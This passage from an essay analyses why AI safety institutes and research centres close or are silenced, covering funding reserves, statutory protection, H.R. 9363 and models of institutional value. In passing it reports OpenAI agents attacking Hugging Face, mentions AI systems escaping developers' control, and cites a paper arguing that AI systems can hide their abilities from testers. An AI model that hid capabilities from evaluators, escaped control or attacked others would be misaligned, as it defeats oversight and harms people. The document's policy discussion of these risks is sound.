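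Founders who want to stay at a university can get part of this protection by contract. They can agree with the university in advance on who would keep the name and the data if they separate, and ask donors to write grants that follow the researchers to a new employer. It is best to negotiate with the university before a large gift arrives, while it still has something to gain by agreeing.

FHI's governance team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left Oxford almost three years before FHI closed. It had grown out of a Yale research group started in 2016 and the Oxford programme of 2017, and dates its founding to 2018.

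GovAI's departure from Oxford began when DeepMind offered its director, Allan Dafoe, a senior post. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the university said that he could not hold both jobs, and that the centre could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he did. GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit. It had already considered setting one up because administration would be much lighter and most of GovAI's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

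The Faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising had begun the year before the announcement. Ben Garfinkel, who became acting director, wrote in the annual report for 2021 that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in both. The freeze may have made the decision to leave easier, though GovAI never gave it as a reason.

The separation took several months. Three senior staff did much of the work, which included setting up new management structures, a website and branding. They also arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism to act as fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages a project's money. GovAI raised $3.8 million for the following years. In the same period, FHI's Research Scholars Programme could not take on new scholars even with a large grant on offer.

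At its relaunch, GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy and two other funders, and advertised for a chief of staff and research fellows. Its office was in the same building as FHI's, and Garfinkel was still an FHI research fellow and head of FHI's AI governance team. His university post therefore still depended on the Faculty, but GovAI's money and power to hire did not. The fiscal sponsorship was meant to be temporary, which was sensible because an institution depends on a sponsor that controls its accounts, just as it depends on a host.

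GovAI gave up its standing as an Oxford research centre and the university's administrative support. It also lost its founder, Dafoe, as full-time director. He became president, an advisory role, while leading a strategy and governance team at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies with an employee of one helping to lead it. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from related decisions, and that it wanted a board on which no single sector (industry, policy or academia) held a majority. It later published a conflict-of-interest policy, and its website said that it did not currently accept money from private companies. These rules are reasonable, but they can't remove Dafoe's interest in DeepMind's success.

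GovAI was also unusually easy to move because it needed no laboratory, had willing donors and already worked with people in many places. Separation works best for groups like this, which mainly need salaries and colleagues. OpenAI's Superalignment team could easily have registered a charity, but it would have lost access to the models and chips it was using. A government institute that left the state would lose its ability to sign agreements on the state's behalf.

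### How long the money lasts

Suppose an institute spends $5 million a year and has $2.5 million in reserve, enough for six months. If it loses a funder that provided 70% of its budget, it falls short by $3.5 million a year, and the reserve lasts about 8.6 months if spending stays the same. If the funder provided 40%, the shortfall is $2 million a year and the reserve lasts 15 months.

The same calculation works for any budget:

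months left = months of reserves / (share of income lost − share of spending cut)

| Share of budget lost | Six months' reserves | Six months' reserves and an immediate 20% cut | Twelve months' reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.6 months | 12 months | 17.1 months |
| 40% | 15 months | 30 months | 30 months |

If an institute loses 40% of its income, cutting spending by 20% keeps it open for as long as adding a second $2.5 million to its reserves would. If it loses 70%, the extra reserves help much more than the cut. Both comparisons assume that cuts take effect immediately, which is optimistic because staff are usually entitled to notice and leases run on. Holding reserves also leaves less money to pay researchers, and some donors hesitate to give to an organization that already has a year's spending saved.

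Having several funders helps only if they are unlikely to stop giving at the same time. Three foundations that get their money from the same entrepreneur's company are in effect one funder. Funders that share a worldview may also lose interest together, even if their money comes from different places.

GovAI no longer depended on a host, but it relied heavily on one funder. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy's share of that total was about four-fifths, though its true share was probably somewhat lower because the figures omit at least two donors that Garfinkel thanked in the annual report. If a funder of that size had withdrawn, six months' reserves would have lasted about seven and a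 half months.

Diversification can also pull research off course. FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union money and examined the ethics of improving human abilities. Sandberg recalls that the staff tried to deliver what the grant required while protecting some time for questions they cared about more. He also quotes someone on FHI's side who blamed the institute's scattered output on having to "chase academic funding pots" because private donors gave too little. The writer feared that donors would then see the less relevant work as a reason not to give. FHI had more freedom once it relied on one large, generous funder, and it's hard to say that this was the wrong choice, since its host closed it before that funder could withdraw support.

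An endowment, a sum invested to fund an institution from its returns, would avoid both problems but would be very expensive. An institute that spends $5 million a year needs $125 million if it withdraws 4% annually. At that rate, the £13.3 million that donors announced for FHI in 2018 would have yielded about £530,000 a year, enough for a handful of researchers.

Donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have little reason to pay for a permanent endowment. A fund designed to run out after ten years would need only about $41 million to spend $5 million a year, assuming a 4% annual return. Such a fund may suit AI safety better than a traditional endowment, although no large institute in the field appears to have tried one.

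### Why politicians protect agencies, and why it often goes badly

A government institute can't become a charity to escape a hostile minister, so the law has to protect it. A statute stops ministers from abolishing it by themselves. A fixed term makes its leader harder to dismiss, a protected budget makes its funding harder to cut, and a duty to publish makes its findings harder to suppress.

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that such protections often produce clumsy agencies because nobody bargaining over an agency's design is mainly trying to make it work well. The politicians who create an agency know that their opponents may one day run it, so they write detailed rules and procedures into the law to constrain future officials, even though those rules will also hamper officials they like. The agency's opponents usually have enough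 votes to demand concessions, and they ask for reviews, appeals and limits that will slow it down. The president, meanwhile, wants to keep control of the agency.

One of his cases was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. Consumer groups got the independent commission they wanted, while business groups got a requirement that it invite outsiders to draft its safety standards.

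In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), David Lewis, whose figures on agency survival supplied the 3.8% hazard rate, studied features that insulate agencies from the president, such as independence from cabinet departments, fixed terms and boards with members from both parties. Congress was more likely to insist on these features when it distrusted the president, and agencies that presidents created by themselves were much less insulated. Lewis also found that insulated agencies lasted longer. This doesn't prove that insulation helped them survive, because Congress may insulate the agencies it values most. The US institute has almost none of these features. It was created by executive action, belongs to a cabinet department and has a single head without a fixed term.

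The Office of Technology Assessment had its own statute, a governing board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and a director with a six-year term. Congress still closed it in 1995 by ending its funding, without repealing the law. So a statute without a secure budget is weak protection, at least against the legislature that passed it. Fees from AI developers could provide money outside the annual budget, but an institute that depends on those fees has a reason not to upset the companies it tests.

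### H.R. 9363

The *AI Security and Innovation Act*, H.R. 9363 (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give the American center a legal basis and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and its other sponsors were the chairman of the House science committee, two other Republicans and one Democrat. The committee approved it unanimously a week later.

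The table compares the four protections and two other relevant provisions with the House Science Committee's starting text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

| Protection | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A center inside NIST, with a list of duties | The section expires five years after enactment |
| Leader | The Commerce Secretary appoints a director within three months | No fixed term and no limit on dismissal |
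| Budget | Authority for $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Congress must still vote the money |
| Publication | The director may publish evaluations | No duty to publish, and developers can keep their information private |
| Staff | Pay up to the vice-president's salary for technical experts | No more than 15 of them |
| Influence | A place in White House discussions of AI policy | No duty on anyone to follow the center's advice |

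The bill would have prevented little of what happened to the center in 2026. The Secretary could still have replaced Burns within days. The bill leaves publication decisions to the director, which is better than leaving them to the White House, but a director who can be removed at any moment may not use that freedom. The bill would have helped most with the center's exclusion from policy discussions that summer, because it entitles the director to take part and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

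A stronger clause could require the center to publish each evaluation within, say, 90 days unless the director certifies a security reason for delay, and to send the full version to Congress in either case. This exception would address the NSA's likely objection to revealing cyber capabilities. Developers might respond by sharing less, since the agreements would remain voluntary.

The $20 million is twice the center's present budget, but Obernolte himself called it "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, telling the committee that nobody could yet know exactly what the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured more money but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. In July Obernolte repeated that the center would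 need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop.

He had asked for that amount before, in a broader draft AI law that he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released earlier in June. That draft would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop also reported. The total would be $300 million, compared with $120 million over six years in H.R. 9363. Both totals are ceilings, and Congress could appropriate less or nothing.

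Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap of 15 experts. The House Science Committee adopted other amendments by voice vote, adding standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessments of trends in autonomous AI research, the subject that later alarmed the British institute's directors.

There was no sign of a full House vote by 1 December 2026. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse at the end of a Congress, so unless both chambers act quickly, the sponsors will have to start again. Obernolte has done so before, after the same committee passed his H.R. 9497 in 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). That bill would have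 created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, but the center was never created. The idea has support in both parties, so it could survive the change of majority, but unanimous committee votes have not yet produced a law.

### A statutory footing for the UK institute

British proposals have focused on giving legal powers to a body other than the AI Security Institute. In November 2026 the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce it. The regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training and block a model's release. The institute would supply technical evidence,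 and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

This would give the institute a permanent customer for its work, and developers would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. But neither change would give the institute a fixed budget, a protected director or a mandate that only Parliament can alter. A minister could still drop a subject from its agenda, as Kyle dropped bias.

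The committee and H.R. 9363 differ on how the findings should be used. In the British plan, a regulator would use evidence from tests to help decide whether to act against a company. The American bill forbids any federal, state or local government to use the information a developer gives the center to regulate that developer's activity. The American approach gives companies more reason to be candid but makes the information less useful than it would be under the British plan. If developers came to see the institute as the regulator's investigator, separating it from the regulator on paper would do little to keep them cooperating.

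Ministers have not committed to such a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government did promise its own AI institute another £120 million that month, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the money came through the budget, and a later budget could take it away.

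A British statute also can't force a foreign government to allow access to AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models before the institute resumed its tests in October. Even a law that made access a condition of selling a model in Britain would not get the institute access if the developer's government forbade the developer to comply.

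### Preparing to close

Some institutions will close no matter how well their founders design them. They can still preserve a good deal if they prepare while they are healthy, because the administrators who would do this work are the first people a failing organization loses.

An institution's archives are the cheapest part of it to preserve. After Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, Princeton University put the office's reports online, where they are still available. FHI's final report is on a website outside Oxford's domain, a sensible precaution after the staff had lost control of the university site. An institute can go further by depositing its papers and data with a library every year, so that it doesn't have to rush to save them in its last month.

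Open software needs even less planning, because other people already have copies. Private tests are harder to preserve. If the American center published PortBench when it closed, developers could train on it, which would destroy much of its value. But the test might be lost if it were left on a departmental server. The center would need to name a custodian in advance, such as a partner institute with its own secure computers, and check that its agreements with developers allow the transfer.

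Testing agreements can't pass to a successor like property, because the developer has to want to work with the new body. The contract can name a possible successor, but joint tests are probably better preparation because they let the company's staff and the successor's staff get to know each other. If the British or American institute closed, the other would know its methods from their joint tests but would not automatically get the same access.

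Staff need notice, help with visas and enough money to look for another job. Institutions seldom budget for this. If the institute in the earlier example sets aside $1 million for notice and severance pay, only $1.5 million of its reserve is left for running costs. If it then loses 70% of its income, it has about five months before it has to start closing, instead of 8.6. If it loses 40%, it has nine months instead of 15. Directors who treat the whole reserve as money for running costs will discover too late that they can't afford an orderly closure.

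But talk of closure can hasten it. Good researchers may leave when they hear that their employer has a plan for shutting down, and a funder may conclude that the directors have lost confidence. A routine annual review is less alarming than a plan written during a crisis. It also spares people what happened at FHI, where Lewis Hammond heard about the closure from an IT worker.

### What insulation costs

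An institution that is out of its patron's reach may also lose the patron's attention. CNA reported that a White House official justified the plan to move three senior CAISSI staff by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could also give political staff more control over test results, which is a serious worry given recent history. But the complaint about coordination was plausible, because the center's tests had little influence when the department restricted Anthropic's models. H.R. 9363 is meant to preserve the center's independence and get it more attention by leaving it in NIST while giving its director access to the White House, though officials might still not listen.

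Legal protection can also slow an institution down. The text of H.R. 9363 that the committee took up lists seven kinds of security threat for the center to examine, including stolen models and tricks that defeat safeguards. The list omits AI systems escaping their developers' control. Less than a month after the committee approved the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A general clause in the bill would let the director take any further action that the center's purposes require, so an energetic director could have responded. A tighter law, the kind Moe's worried politicians prefer, would have limited the staff to the listed threats until Congress amended it.

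Protecting officials from dismissal can also weaken accountability. Officials whom nobody can dismiss may be wrong for years, and a government elected on a promise to change AI policy has a fair claim to change it. The Commons committee's division of labour partly answers this objection, because protecting the people who measure a risk is easier to defend than protecting those who decide how much of it the public should bear. But even measurement involves choosing which risks to test, and Kyle would presumably say that elected ministers should make those choices.

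The same protections would preserve an institution that had stopped being useful. An endowed institute can operate for decades without persuading anyone that its work matters. A safety institute whose methods no longer worked on new models would occupy specialists needed elsewhere. Sandberg was at least glad that FHI had not outlived its purpose.

The five-year limit in H.R. 9363 answers this objection, but it also makes the center easier to close. Opponents of an ordinary statutory agency need a majority to repeal its law, while opponents of this center could end its legal basis just by preventing a vote on renewal. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, that legal basis would expire about nine months before the last year of authorized funding ran out. The Commerce Department could presumably keep the center going without a statute, as it does now, but the center would lose the protection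 the bill had given it. A compulsory review every five years, with the law continuing unless Congress repealed it, would force the same discussion without making closure the default.

### Evaluators outside government

METR is an independent nonprofit, so no university faculty can freeze its hiring and no minister can rewrite its mandate. But it has no legal powers, so it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out that AI companies can limit such evaluators' access and dispense with them. OpenAI's decision to let METR and three other groups assess its systems from inside is encouraging, but OpenAI could reverse it.

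The American center also depends on developers' consent, but a company that turned it away would offend a government with power over exports and contracts. Turning METR away would mainly risk bad publicity. But METR published its findings about the Hugging Face attack in the same summer that the White House stopped the center from reporting on American models. A country with both kinds of evaluator is less likely to lose all outside scrutiny at once, as long as they don't rely on the same developers' goodwill.

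Nonprofits can't easily replace the government's testers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside groups lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that he and a Republican colleague introduced on 10 November would require developers to submit certain models to the NSA for up to 60 days before release. He has an interest in promoting his own bill, but he is right about clearances, because a tester who isn't allowed to see classified information about biological weapons can't check whether a model reproduces it.

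Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations". Those developers could then no longer refuse all outside scrutiny, but they might still be able to pick a lenient assessor if the law let them choose. The rules on how assessors are selected and paid would therefore matter as much as the duty to be assessed.

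Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If something like it became law, an evaluator could keep its access after publishing findings a developer disliked. But the evaluator would need a licence, which the issuer could revoke.

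## Whether building institutions is a good bet

A host, funder or minister may end a new AI safety institution. The money could instead pay researchers directly, and the staff could join existing organizations. Writers who discuss whether founding one is worthwhile disagree mostly about what an institution is for.

### A temporary home for people and ideas

On one view, an institution exists to train people and develop ideas, and little is lost if it closes once it has done so. In a passage that Ough quotes, Sandberg wrote that FHI's usual method was to pick a neglected topic, show that researchers could make progress on it, attract bright people and then let it develop independently. At the gathering after the closure, Toby Ord similarly told former staff that FHI's offspring were alive and well, and that it might be okay if nothing replaced the institute. Bostrom later wrote on his website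 that FHI had "basically served out its purpose" because such work now had much broader support. Sandberg has also passed on a friend's suggestion that every organization should close after 20 years and be rebuilt only if people still need it.

The careers of FHI's best-known alumni fit this view, but these alumni were also consoling themselves. FHI's senior staff had spent years trying to save it, which suggests they thought it still had work to do. The view also assumes that other institutions will be there to employ the alumni. And if training is the only purpose, a fellowship programme would probably cost less than an institute with its own offices and administrators.

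### Access and authority

An institution can also do things its members could not do separately. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, says the UK institute gained a level of access to unreleased models that "no other independent body has achieved". Its staff made good use of that access. Transformer noted in July 2026 that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that British testers had found, but none from the American center, which had less than a third as many staff.

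But others can take such access away. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold the models they launched on 22 September 2026 from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. The institute regained early access in October after the AI minister lobbied for it, according to a Telegraph report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute therefore needed another government's permission, but it had a minister to lobby for it, which a lone researcher would not have had.

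Some of this work could move to private bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors, who can pay higher salaries than governments and expand faster. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions have already appeared over publishing the results.

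Private evaluators are institutions too, so their supporters disagree with supporters of government testing only about which kind of institution to build. The two kinds may also need each other. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the two most prominent proposals for private governance of AI both rely on a competent government office to oversee the private regulators.

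### Exposure to the host

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) comes closest to arguing that institutions are too vulnerable to their hosts' decisions to be worth building. Wallsten, who heads a Washington think tank, cites the American and British institutes as evidence that new government bodies are politically fragile, and FHI as evidence that universities change their priorities. He thinks government bodies that survive become almost impossible to reform or close, and lose their independence to whoever controls their budgets and appointments.

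Wallsten proposes a different kind of institution. It would be freestanding, with about fourteen resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year, an endowment that its donor can't take back, and an office far from any political capital. It would study the incentives of companies and governments, so it would not need access to unreleased models.

Wallsten's precedent is the RAND Corporation, which became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Over about the next fifteen years, RAND and researchers connected with it developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, such as "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's assumption that people behave rationally led to serious miscalculations in Vietnam, and that its model later degraded, partly because of how federal funding worked. He also admits that nobody can know whether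 the same ideas would have emerged without RAND. It is an awkward precedent for an endowed institute, because it relied largely on government money even during those first fifteen years, when it did its most celebrated work.

Wallsten also overstates the recent failures. He describes the American institute as "dismantled" and says something similar happened to the British one, but both were still testing frontier models when he wrote in March 2026. The order that stopped the American center from publishing came three months later and is better evidence for his argument.

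At a 4% withdrawal rate, the endowment would need to be about $300 million, and it would not make the institute fully independent. Wallsten warns that the founders' choices of board, appointment rules and research mandate will shape the institute more than any later declaration of independence.

### Capacity for a crisis

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, treat institutions as options. In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later, and it can be worth buying even if the buyer will probably never use it. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well. Recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and designing legal powers all take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable would probably start too late. They argue that the spending would be justified even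 with a 95% chance of being wasted, because AI may be the most important invention in history.

Watney, who runs public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), compares building institutions to buying a fire extinguisher for a house you don't expect to burn down. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he expects long quiet periods in AI policy, with sudden changes after a shock, and wants capable people and detailed proposals to be ready. He estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the president's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* goes further and proposes a "CAISI+" that would coordinate the federal response to a crisis.

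Watney's claim that a well-funded, well-functioning center has "essentially no downside" assumes that the center will avoid most of what went wrong in 2026. The 95% argument would justify almost any project with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. Money may be plentiful, but Watney expects a shortage of people with the judgement and ambition to build these institutions. A good evaluator who works at one institution is unavailable to another.

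Years of preparation may also be unnecessary. Watney's own examples include NASA, which the United States created within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik. Britain's taskforce became a working institute in seven months. But NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an older aeronautics agency, so its speed is partly evidence that preparation helps. The British taskforce had public money and the support of a prime minister, which a founder can't count on.

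Both government institutes were tested in 2026. The British one was ready in April, when it evaluated Claude Mythos. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said afterwards that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In July, Transformer (whose main funder is Coefficient Giving) wrote that the American center was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and that Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety. Yet the center's tests had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June, and expertise has little option value if nobody has to consult it.

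An institution also has to last until the crisis comes. If the crisis is ten years away, an institution with a 5% annual hazard rate has about a 61% chance of surviving until then, while one with a 15% rate has about a 22% chance. Watney suggests chartering two or three organizations to pursue the same mission by different methods. With three organizations at the 15% rate, the chance that at least one survives rises to 53%, but only if they fail independently, which three offices under the same president would not do.

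### A simple model

A short formula shows how these arguments fit together. Let v be the value of an institution's work each year, h its hazard rate and r the discount rate, which reduces the weight of benefits that arrive later. K is the accumulated value of the institution's people, ideas and tools when it ends. The share s is the part of K that survives counterfactually. The expected value is:

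expected value = (v + h·s·K) / (h + r)

The institution produces v every year until it ends, which happens at rate h. Later years count for less because it may have ended by then and because future value is discounted at rate r, so its work is worth v / (h + r) in total. An ending also releases s·K for others to use, which adds h·s·K to the expected value of each year.

The inputs below are illustrative and do not describe any real institution. One unit is a year's work, so v = 1. The discount rate is 0.05, and K = 5.

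| Surviving share | h = 0.05 | h = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1 / 0.10 = 10 | 1 / 0.20 = 5 |
| s = 0.6 | 1.15 / 0.10 = 11.5 | 1.45 / 0.20 = 7.25 |
| Gain from what survives | 1.5 units, or 15% | 2.25 units, or 45% |

Surviving people and ideas matter most when an institution is fragile, because it is likely to end soon. In this example, though, making the institution more durable adds more value. Reducing the hazard rate from 0.15 to 0.05 adds 5 units if nothing survives and 4.25 units if 60% does, while 60% survival adds only 2.25 units for a fragile institution. Founders should also compare costs, since depositing papers in a library is far cheaper than raising an endowment.

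The comparison depends on r, which should be high for someone who thinks AI safety work has to happen within a few years. At r = 0.20 and s = 0.6, the durable institution is worth 4.6 and the fragile one about 4.1, so durability hardly matters. Wallsten's institute might need a decade or more to produce its main results, so it makes sense only to someone who expects those results to arrive in time.

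### What the model leaves out

The formula does not include the resources an institution uses. Suppose that running the institution uses up 0.9 of the value it produces each year, counting what its staff could have achieved elsewhere. With s = 0.6, the durable institution is now worth (0.1 + 0.15) / 0.10 = 2.5, and the fragile one (0.1 + 0.45) / 0.20 = 2.75. The fragile institution is worth slightly more because it releases its people and ideas sooner. This supports Sandberg's idea of setting a subject free, at least for an institution that no longer produces much more value than it uses up.

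That result depends on K being 5 from the first day, which is unrealistic because a one-year-old institute has trained few people and published little. If K grows by 0.5 a year, reaching 5 after ten years, the expected value of what survives is h·s·0.5 / (h + r)², which is 1.5 units for the durable institution and about 1.1 for the fragile one. After subtracting the same costs, the durable institution is worth 2.5 and the fragile one about 1.6. So closing an institution may be sensible once it has done its main work, but a high risk of early closure is still bad.

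Running an institution can also harm its staff in ways that are hard to put in a budget. According to one tribute written after FHI closed, its operations staff made sacrifices that had terrible consequences for their health and family lives, and sometimes their careers.

The model also assumes that v is positive, but a safety institution can do harm by giving false assurance. Suppose its tests lead developers to fix faults, which reduces accidents per customer by 20%, while the government's apparent approval brings in 30% more customers. Total accidents then rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Greater legal powers would not necessarily solve this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that even compulsory evaluation is not enough if an AI system can hide its abilities from the people testing it.

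The most serious omission is the case of an institution that survives but no longer does its job. After a closure, everyone can see that the work has stopped, and someone may start a replacement. A silenced body hides the gap because it keeps its budget, its name and some of the few people able to do the work. A captured body, which serves the companies or officials it should be checking, can do more damage by approving dangerous models or exaggerating the faults of a rival's models.

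Suppose h now covers both closure and capture, half of these events are captures, and each capture does 5 units of harm before somebody ends it. The average harm per event is then 2.5 units, which cancels most of the 3 units that survive (0.6 × 5). The fragile institution's value falls from 7.25 to about 5.4. If every event were a capture, its value would be 3.5, less than the 5 units of an institution that closed and left nothing behind.

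It is hard to say how often capture happens. The American center was silenced on most of its test results in 2026, but there is no public evidence that anyone altered its findings. The worry about the UK institute is subtler. *Signals in the Noise* notes that testers need to work closely with leading AI companies to see their models, and that this can make a government less willing to pursue stricter enforcement.

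Governments can also misuse the capacity they build. Winter and Bullock cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an apparent abuse of powers meant for foreign adversaries, and they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of this risk. They think it unlikely that skill at testing models would cause much harm by itself, which is reasonable, since testing a model doesn't block a product or punish a company. But officials who can do those things could use a test result as a pretext.

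### What should change the estimates

Anyone using the formula for a real institution would have to estimate h and s and revise them as evidence arrives. These observations should count:

| Observation | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The institution keeps its budget and mandate under a new government | Lower h | Its support is broader than one patron |
| Its host stops replacing people who leave | Raise h | The host can now end it by waiting |
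| Its main funders get their money from the same donor | Raise h | One loss could remove most of its income |
| Members stay in the field much more often than applicants who narrowly missed a place | Raise s | The institution probably changed their careers |
| Outsiders keep its software working after it ends | Raise s | The tool no longer depends on the institution's staff |
| Another group reaches the same idea independently | Lower s | The idea would have existed anyway |
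| Few other employers are hiring when it ends | Lower s | Its people are more likely to leave the field |

A name change alone is weak evidence about h. If the budget and staff stay the same, the host may have decided to keep the institution.

The two estimates can also be linked. If a major donor collapses, many institutions may close at once, just when their staff most need other employers. A fragile institution may therefore have a low s as well as a high h. With h = 0.15 and s = 0.2, its value in the original example is 5.75 instead of 7.25, and most of the benefit of surviving people and ideas disappears.

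The best evidence about capture is how an institution handles findings that embarrass its host or the companies it tests. If it publishes them and keeps its access and budget, the estimated risk of capture should fall. Silence is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the testers found nothing or were stopped from reporting what they found.
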